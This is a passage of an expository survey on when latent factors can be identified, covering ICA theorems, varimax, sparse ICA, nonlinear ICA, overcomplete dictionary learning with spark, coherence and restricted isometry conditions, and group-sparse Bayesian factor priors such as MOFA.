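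Let M = BW, so the candidate components are Mz. Any two components are independent, so a non-normal factor can enter only one of them, and its column in M has a single nonzero entry. Because M is invertible, these entries lie in different rows. If no factor is normal, M therefore only reorders and rescales the factors. If one factor is normal, its column must have a nonzero entry in the one remaining row. A second nonzero entry would make two components correlated, because the normal factor would enter both. The argument fails with two normal factors, because M could mix them by a rotation.

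Theis also gives a more direct proof. In *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* (2004), he starts from the fact that variables are independent exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of their log density is diagonal everywhere. For two factors, the log density has the form g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂), and after the 45-degree rotation its mixed second derivative is

½(g₂″(z₂) − g₁″(z₁))

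This is zero at all values of z₁ and z₂ only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. The log densities are then quadratic with the same curvature, so the factors are normal with the same variance.

The theorem assumes that the distribution of x is known exactly. In a finite sample, a slightly non-normal factor is hard to distinguish from a normal one. With n observations of a normal variable, the sample excess kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/n), or 0.1 for 2,400 observations. If two factors each have an excess kurtosis of 0.2, a 45-degree rotation would lower both values to 0.1. That change is about one standard error, so a few thousand observations would be too few to estimate the angle well from kurtosis alone.

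Independence may be the harder assumption to defend. Two pathways that both become active when cells divide are correlated, so the theorem does not apply. Bing and colleagues could allow such correlations because they relied on pure variables.

### More factors than variables

No matrix can recover three voices from two microphone recordings, but the data may still determine how the voices were mixed. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, distinguish three properties. Up to the usual ambiguities, a model is separable if some matrix recovers the factors from x, identifiable if the data determine the columns of W, and unique if the data also determine the distribution of each factor.

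Separability requires at least as many variables as factors, and Eriksson and Koivunen show that Comon's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. But W is identifiable for any number of factors, even with only two observed variables, if no factor is normal and no two columns of W are multiples of each other.

Suppose that the two microphones record

x₁ = z₁ + z₃ and x₂ = z₂ + z₃

so the columns of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The theorem does not need sparse factors, but it is easiest to picture with them. If each speaker is usually silent, many points in a plot of x₁ against x₂ lie on three lines: the horizontal axis when only the first speaker talks, the vertical axis for the second, and the diagonal for the third. These lines reveal the columns of W.

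An observation alone does not determine the factor values. For example, (3, 2) could come from the code (3, 2, 0), from (1, 0, 2), or more generally from (3 − t, 2 − t, t) for any number t. Knowing more about the factors can help. If each factor is randomly 1 or −1, six of the eight possible codes give unique observations, and the other two, (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), both give (0, 0). Limiting the number of active factors, as in sparse coding, can also single out one code.

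Comon's allowance of one normal factor disappears here. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, gives an example with two normal ones:

x₁ = s₁ + n₁ + n₂ and x₂ = s₂ + n₁ − n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are standard normal, s₁ and s₂ are not normal, and all four are independent. The sum and difference of n₁ and n₂ are themselves independent, so two factors that each affect one variable explain the data completely. So do four factors, with the two normal ones rotated by any angle. The columns for s₁ and s₂ stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1) throughout, but the data do not determine the other columns or even the number of factors. This matters for noisy measurements, because noise in one variable behaves like an extra factor that affects only that variable. Every noisy factor model is in this sense an ICA model with more factors than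 variables, and normal noise takes it outside the theorem.

Uniqueness can fail even when W is identifiable. Eriksson shows this with the three columns from the microphone example, using characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability distributions. If the characteristic functions of z₁ and z₂ are zero outside the interval from −1 to 1, the distribution of the data depends on the characteristic function of z₃ only between −2 and 2. Two different distributions of z₃ can have characteristic functions that agree on that interval. In Eriksson's example, one distribution is continuous and the other allows only multiples of π/2, but both give the same distribution of the data. Such cases are contrived. If the factors are non-normal with finite variances, and their characteristic functions are never zero, ten variables can determine the distributions of up to 220 factors for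 all but a few exceptional matrices.

In theory, identifiability extends to a language model's dictionary with thousands more atoms than coordinates. However, the concepts behind such a dictionary are hardly independent, since a mention of Canada activates both "country" and "North America". Eriksson also links a practical limit to the central limit theorem. When many factors contribute to each variable, the variables become nearly normal, and the departures from normality that ICA needs become hard to detect.

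### Varimax and heavy-tailed factors

Kaiser's varimax rotation can also serve as an ICA method. In the version that Rohe and Zeng study, PCA first reduces the data to a few uncorrelated coordinates. Varimax then chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared coordinates along each axis, summed over the axes. After PCA, the mean of the squares is the same at every rotation, so this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the fourth powers.

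The kurtosis formula shows when varimax recovers the original factors. If two factors both have excess kurtosis κ, the excess kurtoses of the two axes rotated by θ add up to 2κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This sum is largest at the original axes when κ is positive, and at 45 degrees from them when κ is negative. For the two random signs, varimax would choose the wrong rotation, because the excess kurtosis of each axis is −1 at 45 degrees and −2 at the original axes.

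Rohe and Zeng assume that the factors are independent and leptokurtic, meaning that each has positive excess kurtosis (roughly, heavier tails than a normal distribution). They prove that varimax then finds the true factors up to order and sign when the distribution is known, and that its estimates converge to these factors as the data matrix grows.

The result uses code sparsity. Take a factor that is zero in 90% of observations and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its variance and fourth moment are both 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10, far above the normal value of 3. Rohe and Zeng prove that any factor that is zero with probability above 5/6 is leptokurtic, provided that it is not always zero and has a finite fourth moment. This does not require zeros in the loadings. Rohe and Zeng also rotate the loadings separately, which works if the loadings resemble independent draws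 from heavy-tailed distributions. Sparsity in the loadings can produce these heavy tails, just as code sparsity makes the factors leptokurtic.

This gives a statistical reason for an old practice. In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that sparsity could settle the choice of rotation, and he later recalled "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He plotted pairs of factors and looked for radial streaks, with most points near the origin or along two lines. A round cloud left him unconvinced, however he drew the axes. Independent normal factors produce a round cloud, and streaks are a sign of heavy tails.

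Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, described by which of 102,660 words each article contained. Outliers can also produce heavy tails, and Rohe and Zeng first had to remove twelve of the fifty principal components because a few articles dominated them. Varimax then aligned the streaks with the axes. The streaks are good evidence that the components are not normal, but they cannot show that the topics behind them are independent.

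Varimax can also fail when the factors' tails are only slightly heavy. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions on the sample size, number of factors and kurtosis under which varimax works or fails, and leaves the sharpest conditions for consistency to future work. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) keeps the leptokurtic assumption and proposes a method that finds the rotation one axis at a time.

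### Normal factors and a sparse loading matrix

None of this helps when two or more factors are normal, so identification must again rely on zeros in W. Abrahamsen and Rigollet (2018), in *Sparse Gaussian ICA*, recover W from the covariance matrix alone if the entries of W are random and mostly zero. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, instead ask which patterns of zeros are sufficient to identify W. They keep the noiseless model with as many factors as variables, and look for the matrix with the fewest nonzero entries that reproduces the covariance.

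Their main condition, structural variability, requires the patterns of any two columns to differ in more than one row. To see why, take three genes and three factors, and rotate the first two columns by 45 degrees:

```
               W                   rotated
gene 1     1   0   0           0.71  0.71   0
gene 2     1   1   0            0    1.41   0
gene 3     1   0   1           0.71  0.71   1
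```

The rotation creates a zero for gene 2 but removes the zeros for genes 1 and 3, the two rows where the columns differed. The number of nonzero entries rises from five to six, so a search for the sparsest matrix would reject the rotated version. Without gene 3 and the third factor, the columns differ only in the row for gene 1. The rotation then gains one zero and loses one, so both versions have three nonzero entries. Ng and colleagues prove that structural variability is necessary, because whenever it fails, some other matrix is at least as sparse and fits equally well.

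It is not sufficient. Consider three factors arranged in a ring:

```
          factor 1   factor 2   factor 3
gene 1       ×          0          ×
gene 2       ×          ×          0
gene 3       0          ×          ×
```

Any two columns of the pattern differ in two rows. But the pattern has six nonzero entries, and a lower triangular matrix with six nonzero entries can reproduce any covariance matrix of three variables. Ng and colleagues therefore also require that W can be made lower triangular by reordering its rows and columns. The researcher does not need to know this order, unlike with the triangular constraints of the previous section. Their third condition, faithfulness, excludes accidental cancellations between loadings and holds for almost all loading values. Under these conditions, the sparsest matrix that fits the covariance and can be reordered into triangular form is the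 true W, up to the order and signs of its columns.

The triangular condition is stronger than it looks, because the last column of an invertible triangular matrix has a single nonzero entry, so at least one factor must affect only one variable. If the model included noise, that factor would be indistinguishable from the noise in its variable, as the previous section showed. The theorem also requires W to be square, which for gene data would mean as many pathways as genes. It gives a precise answer for noiseless mixtures but does not apply to the factor models that geneticists use.

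Searching over all patterns of zeros would take too long, so Ng and colleagues replace the search with a smooth optimisation. They treat a candidate matrix A as a directed graph, with an arrow for each nonzero entry off the diagonal. Reordering the rows and columns in the same way makes A triangular exactly when the graph has no cycles, apart from arrows that lead from a node to itself. The function

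g(A) = tr Σₖ (A₀ ∗ A₀)ᵏ, with k from 2 to the number of variables

measures the cycles. Here A₀ is A with its diagonal set to zero, ∗ is entrywise multiplication and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each power adds up the closed walks of one length, so g(A) is zero only if there are none.

One version of Ng and colleagues' estimator, SparseICA, minimises a sparsity penalty under the constraints that g(A) = 0 and AAᵀ equals the sample covariance. The other version adds the penalty to the negative log-likelihood of a normal model and keeps only the constraint on g. The penalty rises for small loadings and then levels off, which avoids shrinking the large ones. Because the problem has local optima, Ng and colleagues start from 30 random points and select among the solutions.

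They tested both versions on simulated mixtures of ten factors, with ten trials per setting. When all factors were normally distributed and the loading patterns met the conditions, SparseICA recovered the factors much better than FastICA, a widely used algorithm that relies on non-normality. They also removed the triangular constraint from their method and ran it on matrices that violated the conditions, and it did worse. That comparison changes the method and the data at once, so it cannot show how much each condition contributes.

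Another experiment used 1,000 observations and varied the proportion of normal factors from none to all, with the rest exponentially distributed. SparseICA was about equally accurate throughout, while FastICA did well with few normal factors and became less accurate as their number grew. These results support SparseICA on data built to satisfy its assumptions. Ng and colleagues did not test it on real data, and they list the lack of a finite-sample analysis as a limitation.

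### Nonlinear mixing

If the observed variables can depend on the factors in any nonlinear way, assuming that the factors are independent does almost nothing to identify them. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) shows that there are always infinitely many solutions, and that these differ in more than the order and scale of the factors.

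An example makes this plausible. We can replace each child's weight with its percentile among children of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so they are a valid pair of independent factors. We could also start from weight and compute percentiles of height. By the same reasoning, any observed variable could be a factor.

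Non-normality no longer helps identify the factors when the model is nonlinear, because such a model can stretch each factor's scale until its distribution is normal. Any rotation of the stretched factors then gives another independent pair, as in the Gaussian model.

One remedy is to restrict the mixing function. If each observed variable is a product of powers of positive factors, taking logarithms turns the problem into linear ICA. Eriksson describes a family of such models and the post-nonlinear model, in which each sensor applies its own distortion to a linear mixture. Other researchers use additional observed information, such as a label on which the factors' distributions depend.

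Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, use zeros instead, where a zero means that an observed variable does not respond to a factor, so the corresponding derivative is always zero. Their condition, structural sparsity, requires that for every factor, some group of observed variables has only that factor in common. A pure variable, like the anchor features of Moran and colleagues, forms such a group by itself, but the condition can hold without pure variables. In the ring pattern above, genes 1 and 2 share only factor 1, genes 2 and 3 only factor 2, and genes 1 and 3 only factor 3.

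For linear mixtures of normal factors, a triangular pattern with the same number of nonzero entries fits as well as the ring, so structural sparsity alone cannot identify the factors. The nonlinear theorem must also rely on assumptions about how the mixing function varies. Structural sparsity also excludes nested patterns. In the triangular example from Ng and colleagues, factor 2 affects only gene 2, which factor 1 also affects, so no group of genes has factor 2 as its only shared factor.

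Additional variables make the condition easier to meet. In that example, adding a fourth gene that responded only to factor 2 and a fifth that responded only to factor 3 would be enough. The original theorem did not cover this case because it required a one-to-one mixing function with as many variables as factors. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the result to cases with more variables than factors, showing that structural sparsity still identifies the factors up to trivial ambiguities, without assumptions about their distributions.

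## Sparse codes with more features than dimensions

Two recordings of three voices can be enough to find the mixing matrix, but not to recover the voices. An overcomplete dictionary has the same problem on a larger scale. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a single language model activation may have several valid decompositions.

Sparse coding deals with this by assuming that each code is k-sparse, meaning it has at most k nonzero entries. The factors no longer need to be independent. Whether the assumption is strong enough depends on the dictionary and, if the dictionary must also be learned, on which atoms occur together in the data.

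### One point with three codes

Suppose we know the dictionary, and it consists of three atoms in the plane: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 1) then has three codes with two active atoms each:

(2, 1) = 2a₁ + a₂

(2, 1) = a₁ + √2 a₃

(2, 1) = −a₂ + 2√2 a₃

Limiting the code to two active atoms does not distinguish between them. Many SAEs also require the code to be non-negative, which Chen and colleagues justify by noting that a feature's opposite would often be a different or even contradictory concept. Here, that requirement rules out only the third code. If a₁ stands for "muddy footprint", a₂ for "broken window" and a₃ for "burglary", the first code describes two pieces of evidence, while the second describes one piece of evidence and a conclusion. More data would not help us choose between these two codes, because we already know the dictionary.

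### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. In the example it is 3, since no two atoms are multiples of each other but a₁ + a₂ − √2 a₃ = 0. Subtracting this equation's coefficients from the first code gives the second, and subtracting them again gives the third.

Every k-sparse code is unique if 2k is smaller than the spark. To prove this, suppose that z and z′ are k-sparse and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z and z′ were different, some set of at most 2k atoms would be linearly dependent, which is impossible because 2k is smaller than the spark. The converse also holds. If some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, we can move half of the terms in the dependence to the other side of the equation, which gives two different k-sparse codes for the same point.

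In n dimensions, any n + 1 atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1 and k can be at most n/2. Garfinkle and Hillar show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) that almost every dictionary with n ≥ 2k meets the condition, however many atoms it has. By this standard, 768 dimensions would be enough for codes with 384 active atoms.

However, a result that holds for almost every dictionary may not hold for the one a researcher has learned, and deciding whether a given dictionary meets the condition is NP-hard. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the size of the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained, a direct check would involve about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. The spark also depends only on exact linear dependence, but sets of atoms that are almost dependent cause nearly as much trouble when the data are noisy.

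### Coherence and restricted isometry

Mutual coherence, μ, is much easier to compute. For atoms of length 1, it is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. It is 0 if all atoms are orthogonal and 1 if two of them are parallel or opposite.

Coherence gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose that p atoms are dependent, and solve the equation for the atom with the largest coefficient. This atom is then a weighted sum of the other p − 1, with no weight above 1 in absolute value. Its inner product with itself is 1, and each of the other atoms contributes at most μ, so 1 ≤ (p − 1)μ. Hence the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and k-sparse codes are unique whenever

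k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The bound is conservative. When 4,096 atoms share 768 dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least 0.0325. Even for the best possible dictionary of this size, the bound therefore guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 15 active atoms, fewer than the 40 in the SAEs.

Restricted isometry concerns whole sets of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level 2k if, for some δ below 1,

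(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every 2k-sparse z. The difference between two k-sparse codes is 2k-sparse, so the left-hand inequality makes k-sparse codes unique. It also limits the effect of noise. If two codes both reconstruct x to within a distance η, then their reconstructions are at most 2η apart, and the codes themselves are at most 2η/√(1 − δ) apart. With δ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, that is about 0.28.

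Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) state in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that finding a sparse code must be unstable under noise unless the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. Random dictionaries usually have this structure, and Hillar and Sommer (2011) state in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that they need only a constant times k log(m/k) dimensions, where m is the number of atoms. For a learned dictionary, restricted isometry is as hard to verify as the spark condition, so Nelson and colleagues test it only on combinations of atoms that occur in the data.

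### From shared supports to single atoms

Now suppose we have only the observations. The support of an observation is the set of atoms active in it, and observations with the same support all lie in the subspace that those atoms span. Dictionary learning is possible because these subspaces intersect.

Take five atoms in four dimensions: the four coordinate axes and f = (1, 1, 1, 1). Any four of them are independent, so the spark is 5 and codes with two active atoms are unique. Here are six observations:

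| Observations | Active atoms (hidden from us) |
|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2, 2), (5, 3, 3, 3) | axis 1 and f |
| (2, 5, 2, 2), (1, −1, 1, 1), (3, 4, 3, 3) | axis 2 and f |

The observations in the top row lie in the plane where the last three coordinates are equal. Any two observations lie in some plane, so the first two are no evidence of a shared support, but a third in the same plane would be a remarkable coincidence without one. The observations in the bottom row lie in the plane where coordinates 1, 3 and 4 are equal. A vector in both planes must have four equal coordinates, so the planes meet in the line through f. This line determines the atom f up to sign and length, although f never occurred alone.

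The same reasoning works for any dictionary whose k-sparse codes are unique. If a vector lies in the subspaces spanned by two supports, it has a k-sparse code on each. Codes are unique, so these two are the same and use only atoms in both supports. The intersection of the subspaces is therefore exactly the span of the shared atoms. If two supports share several atoms, we can intersect with further supports until only one atom remains.

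This does not yet exclude a completely different dictionary that fits the same data. Hillar and Sommer rule it out by counting. Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k of m atoms, and suppose that each support occurs in k·C(m, k) observations. A competing dictionary with m atoms also has only C(m, k) supports, so at least k of the observations that share a true support must also share a support in the competing dictionary. If the observations are in general position, those k span the subspace of their true support. They also lie in a subspace of the competing dictionary with at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal. Every subspace of the true dictionary is therefore also a subspace of the competing one, and intersecting these subspaces gives the same atoms in both.

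### How many observations are enough

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved the earliest of these theorems in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. They assume that 2k is smaller than the spark and that every possible support occurs in at least k + 1 observations, which span k dimensions. They also assume that no k + 1 observations with different supports lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Hillar and Sommer point out that the proof also places conditions on the competing dictionary and its codes. Their own theorem avoids these conditions but requires more data.

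Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that excluding accidental subspaces "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start". The objection is fair for a fixed data set, where nobody could check the condition, but it is weaker for random codes, because Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 random observations from each support are enough for uniqueness with probability one.

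Requiring every possible support is unrealistic for language, where most combinations of concepts never occur. Garfinkle and Hillar require only a selection of supports. Each atom must belong to the same number of them, and the supports that contain it must have no other atom in common. If we arrange the five atoms in a circle, the five pairs of neighbours are enough, since each atom belongs to two pairs that share no other atom.

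| Theorem | Dictionary | Supports that must occur | Sufficient observations | Five atoms, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | spark above 2k | all | (k + 1)·C(m, k), without accidental subspaces | 30 |
| Hillar and Sommer | spark above 2k | all | k·C(m, k)², in general position | 200 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes | spark above 2k | all | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 30 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | atoms in any two of the chosen supports independent | m neighbouring groups in a circle | m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m | 55 |

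All four counts contain C(m, k), which is about 3 × 10⁹⁶ for 4,096 atoms and k = 40. Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of supports in this case to 4,096, but still require an astronomical number of observations from each. These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In simulations with small dictionaries, Garfinkle and Hillar found that their counting argument almost always works with a small fraction of the stated number. The theorems therefore establish that sparse data can determine an overcomplete dictionary, but they require far too much data to certify one learned from a realistic amount of text.

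### Noise and a dictionary of the wrong size

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise. If another dictionary of the right size uses k-sparse codes to reconstruct every noiseless observation to within a small enough error ε, each of its atoms is within C₁ε of a true atom after matching order and scale. The constant C₁ is large when the subspaces meet at small angles, or when observations with the same support are nearly dependent.

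The number of true atoms is rarely known, and the theorem covers dictionaries that are somewhat too large. For example, suppose 4,096 atoms form a 64 by 64 grid, and each row and each column is a support with 64 active atoms. These 128 supports have the required property because each atom is the only one shared by its row and column. A learned dictionary with 100 extra atoms must then contain at least 3,996 of the true atoms, up to the error from noise. A dictionary with fewer than 4,096 atoms could not fit the data as closely as the theorem requires.

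The theorem can hold even when the codes are not unique. In one of their examples, the atoms are the coordinate axes of a five-dimensional space and v = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). These six atoms are arranged in a circle, and only neighbours occur together. Axes 1, 3 and 5 and v are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and codes with two active atoms are not always unique. However, those four atoms cannot be split into two neighbouring pairs, and enough data still determine the dictionary. The observation v minus axis 5, for example, also equals the sum of axes 1 and 3, so someone who has learned the dictionary perfectly could still assign it the wrong code. Nelson and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs, in which two encoders with the same dictionary are equally accurate but activate different atoms.

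### Square dictionaries need far less data

The counts are much lower when the atoms are linearly independent. The dictionary then has no more atoms than dimensions, and after removing unused dimensions we can treat it as square. Multiplying the data by its inverse then gives the codes, so only the dictionary has to be identified.

Cohen and Gillis look at hyperplanes, each spanned by all atoms except one. With r atoms, an observation with at most k active ones lies on at least r − k of these hyperplanes. The dictionary is unique if every hyperplane contains at least

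⌊r(r − 2)/(r − k)⌋ + 1

observations, any r − 1 of them independent. For three atoms, two of them active at a time, the number is four. A competing dictionary also consists of three planes. If none of them is the true plane, each cuts it in a single line and can contain only one of the four observations, which leaves one uncovered.

Cohen and Gillis disproved an earlier published theorem by finding an arrangement of nine observations, three on each of three planes, that has exactly two factorisations. The arrangement needs a special alignment that random data would almost never have. Nine observations can be enough for a unique factorisation if the planes contain four, three and two, because once a plane is known, its observations no longer need covering.

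For 100 atoms with 50 active, their theorem requires 197 well-spread observations on each hyperplane. Each observation lies on 50 hyperplanes, so the theorem requires at least 394 observations in total, compared with about 5 × 10³⁰ under the conditions of Aharon and colleagues. Later work on square dictionaries, which *BLISS* (2026) reviews, uses geometric conditions on the codes and recovers the dictionary by minimising a volume.

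In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) assume random codes in which each of n atoms is active independently with probability p. They prove that a constant times n log n observations determine a square dictionary with high probability if p is at least 1/n and below a fixed constant. For the sparsest codes, the number of observations could not be much smaller, because every atom has to appear at least once.

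The proof considers one atom's activations across all observations. If each atom is active in 10% of observations, a mixture of two atoms' activations is nonzero in about 19%. The true activation patterns are therefore the sparsest ones that linear combinations of the measured coordinates can produce, and any other dictionary would have denser codes.

### A unique answer can be hard to find

Hillar and Sommer explain that, under their conditions, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with k-sparse codes must have found the true dictionary. They leave open when a method will achieve such a reconstruction, and none of these uniqueness theorems guarantees that a practical algorithm will find the dictionary.

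Finding the sparsest code is hard even when the dictionary is known. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) call it a classical problem of combinatorial search. In *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, Donoho and Elad (2003) study basis pursuit, a common substitute that minimises the sum of the absolute code entries instead of the number of nonzero entries. For the point (2, 1), this sum is 3 for the first code, 2.41 for the second and 3.83 for the third. Basis pursuit therefore returns the second code, even if the point came from the first, 2a₁ + a₂.

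Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy alternative that picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the observation, fits it, and repeats the search on the residual. For (2, 1) it picks a₃ first, because the inner product is 2.12 for a₃ and 2 for a₁, so it cannot return 2a₁ + a₂ in two steps either. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp gives a condition under which both methods find the sparsest code and shows that sufficiently incoherent dictionaries meet it for every sparse signal.

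An unknown dictionary makes the search much harder. Cohen and Gillis describe a brute-force algorithm that always finds the answer under their conditions. It tests sets of observations until it finds one that fits in a hyperplane. In the example with 100 atoms, there are about 10¹¹⁷ ways to choose 197 of the 394 observations.

Spielman and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that searches for a weighted sum of the measured coordinates that is close to zero in most observations, again using the sum of absolute values in place of the number of nonzero values. To rule out the all-zero solution, it requires the weighted sum to equal 1 at one chosen observation, or at the sum of two. It repeats this for many choices and keeps the n sparsest independent results.

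The guarantee for this algorithm is weaker than the uniqueness theorem in two ways. It requires about n² log² n observations instead of n log n, although Spielman and colleagues conjecture that fewer would do. More seriously, it allows only about √n active atoms per observation, and they prove that methods of this kind fail above roughly √(n log n), even when the data still determine a unique answer. Uniqueness holds up to some fixed percentage of the dictionary, whatever its size, whereas √n is only 1% of a dictionary of 10,000 atoms.

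### Where the conditions fail

The method of intersecting subspaces cannot separate two atoms that always occur together. Every support that contains one also contains the other, so any intersection that contains one of them contains the whole plane they span, and any two independent directions in that plane fit the data equally well.

It is enough for the dependence to run in one direction. Suppose that "country" is never active without "noun", while "noun" often occurs alone. Then, for any number c,

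z₁·noun + z₂·country = (z₁ − cz₂)·noun + z₂·(country + c·noun)

The atom for "noun" can be identified, but any multiple c of it can be added to the atom for "country" without adding an active atom to any code. Requiring non-negative codes does not prevent this, since a negative c only increases the entry for "noun". If "noun" is always half as strong as "country" when both are active, c = ½ even removes "noun" from those codes, so the wrong dictionary gives sparser codes than the right one. Garfinkle and Hillar exclude such cases through their condition on supports, and Nelson and colleagues make a similar assumption for SAEs. The assumption is strong, because concepts in language often form hierarchies of this kind.

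Nearly parallel atoms satisfy the spark condition but make the codes sensitive to noise. With the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), the observation (1, 0) is coded by the first atom alone, but noise of 0.01 in the second coordinate moves the entire code to the second atom. A dictionary that contains exactly opposite atoms, d and −d, has spark 2, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply for any k. Adding the same amount to the coefficients of both atoms leaves the reconstruction unchanged, even in a non-negative code. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite pairs.

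The theorems also assume that the researcher allows the right number of active atoms. Suppose that every observation has k active atoms but the model allows k + 1, and replace the atom d₁ by d₁ − d₂. An observation z₁d₁ + z₃d₃ then becomes

z₁(d₁ − d₂) + z₁d₂ + z₃d₃

This replacement uses one more atom, which the model permits, and the entries are still non-negative. A single spare unit is therefore enough to make the solution non-unique, whatever the data. Garfinkle and Hillar also analyse a version of the problem that minimises the total number of active atoms, which would penalise the replacement, but a model with a fixed k has no such penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that if k is too small, the wrong dictionary can fit better than the true one. A k that is too large is no easier to detect from the fit, because allowing more active atoms never raises the lowest achievable reconstruction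 error.

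## Group-sparse priors without named feature sets

In a Gaussian factor model, the loading matrix W and a rotated version WR fit the data equally well. The methods described so far remove this ambiguity by fixing zeros in advance or by searching for the sparsest rotation. Bayesian methods build the expectation of zeros into a prior, a probability distribution for the loadings that the researcher chooses before seeing the data. The posterior density of W is proportional to its likelihood times its prior density. Since W and WR have the same likelihood, the ratio of their posterior densities equals the ratio of their prior densities.

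### How strongly a prior can favour sparse loadings

Suppose four variables have loading rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the noise variances are known, since two variables per factor are too few to estimate them. The absolute loadings add up to 4. After a 45-degree rotation, all eight loadings have absolute value 0.71, and the sum is 5.66.

A Laplace prior of scale 1 gives each loading w a density proportional to exp(−|w|). The original matrix therefore has a prior density exp(5.66 − 4), or about 5, times that of the rotated one. With forty such variables, twenty per factor, the sums of |w| are 40 and 56.6, and the ratio is about 16 million. Each additional variable increases the ratio, but additional observations do not.

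This number depends on the prior. A Laplace prior of scale 0.5 would give a factor of 27, and one of scale 2 a factor of 2.3. A normal prior with the same variance for every loading would give exactly 1, because its density depends only on the sum of the squared loadings, which rotation doesn't change.

Smaller rotations raise the sum less. At angle θ, the sum for four variables is 4(|cos θ| + |sin θ|). With unlimited data, the posterior contains only rotations and reflections of W, weighted by the prior. About half of its probability lies more than 13 degrees from the nearest sparse solution. With forty variables, the corresponding angle is about 1 degree. W is still not identifiable in the strict sense, but the remaining uncertainty is small when there are many variables and the loadings are truly sparse.

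### One scale for each factor and data source

Researchers often measure the same samples in several ways, for example by recording gene activity and protein levels in each tissue sample. A factor may affect one or more of these data sources, in any combination. With ten sources there are 1,023 possible combinations, too many to give each its own set of factors.

Group factor analysis avoids listing them. It puts all variables into one loading matrix and gives every combination of data source m and factor k a precision αₘₖ, the inverse of a variance:

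wⱼₖ ~ N(0, 1/αₘₖ), αₘₖ ~ Gamma(a, b)

for every variable j in source m. If the data give no support for factor k in source m, αₘₖ becomes large and all the loadings in that block shrink towards zero together. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination. The result is group sparsity, with whole blocks of zeros.

Early versions drew the precisions independently. Klami, Virtanen and colleagues (2014), in *Group Factor Analysis*, replaced this with

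log αₘₖ = uₘ·vₖ + aₘ + bₖ

where uₘ and vₖ are short vectors, so that similar sources tend to share factors. With vectors of length 2, a model of 100 sources and 20 factors needs 360 such parameters, whereas a table of correlations between the sources would have 4,950 entries. The sources can also be parts of one data set, and in one application Klami and colleagues divided genomic variables by functional pathway. These groups cannot overlap, however, and nothing ties a factor to a particular pathway.

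To see which rotations group sparsity excludes, add a second data source to the four variables:

```
                     factor 1   factor 2   factor 3
source A   var. 1        1          0          0
           var. 2        1          0          0
           var. 3        0          1          0
           var. 4        0          1          0
source B   var. 5        0          0          1
           var. 6        0          0          1
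```

Rotating factors 1 and 3 by 45 degrees makes both active in both sources. This removes two blocks of zeros, and the prior penalises this heavily. Rotating factors 1 and 2 leaves every block of zeros intact. Once we average over αₘₖ, the prior depends on a block of loadings only through its sum of squares. In source A, that sum is 2 for both factors before and after the rotation, so the prior density is the same.

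If the two sums differ, the prior favors some solutions over others, but it doesn't favor zeros. When the gamma prior is nearly flat, the density is highest where the two columns are orthogonal within the source, as in PCA. Klami and colleagues note that with a single group their model is equivalent to Bayesian PCA. Two sparse factors that share genes are usually not orthogonal, so the prior can pull the solution away from them. At the other extreme, with one variable per group, every loading has its own scale and the model becomes sparse factor analysis.

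### Zeros within a data source

Separating factors that are active in the same sources requires sparsity at the level of single loadings. Multi-Omics Factor Analysis (MOFA), a method for combining several kinds of molecular measurements, adds this to the group prior. According to *MOFA+*, which describes a later version, MOFA builds on group factor analysis and keeps its relevance scales. *Joint multi-omics discriminant analysis with consistent representation learning using PANDA* writes out the full prior, which in the present notation is

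wⱼₖ = sⱼₖ ŵⱼₖ, ŵⱼₖ ~ N(0, 1/αₘₖ), sⱼₖ ~ Bernoulli(θₘₖ)

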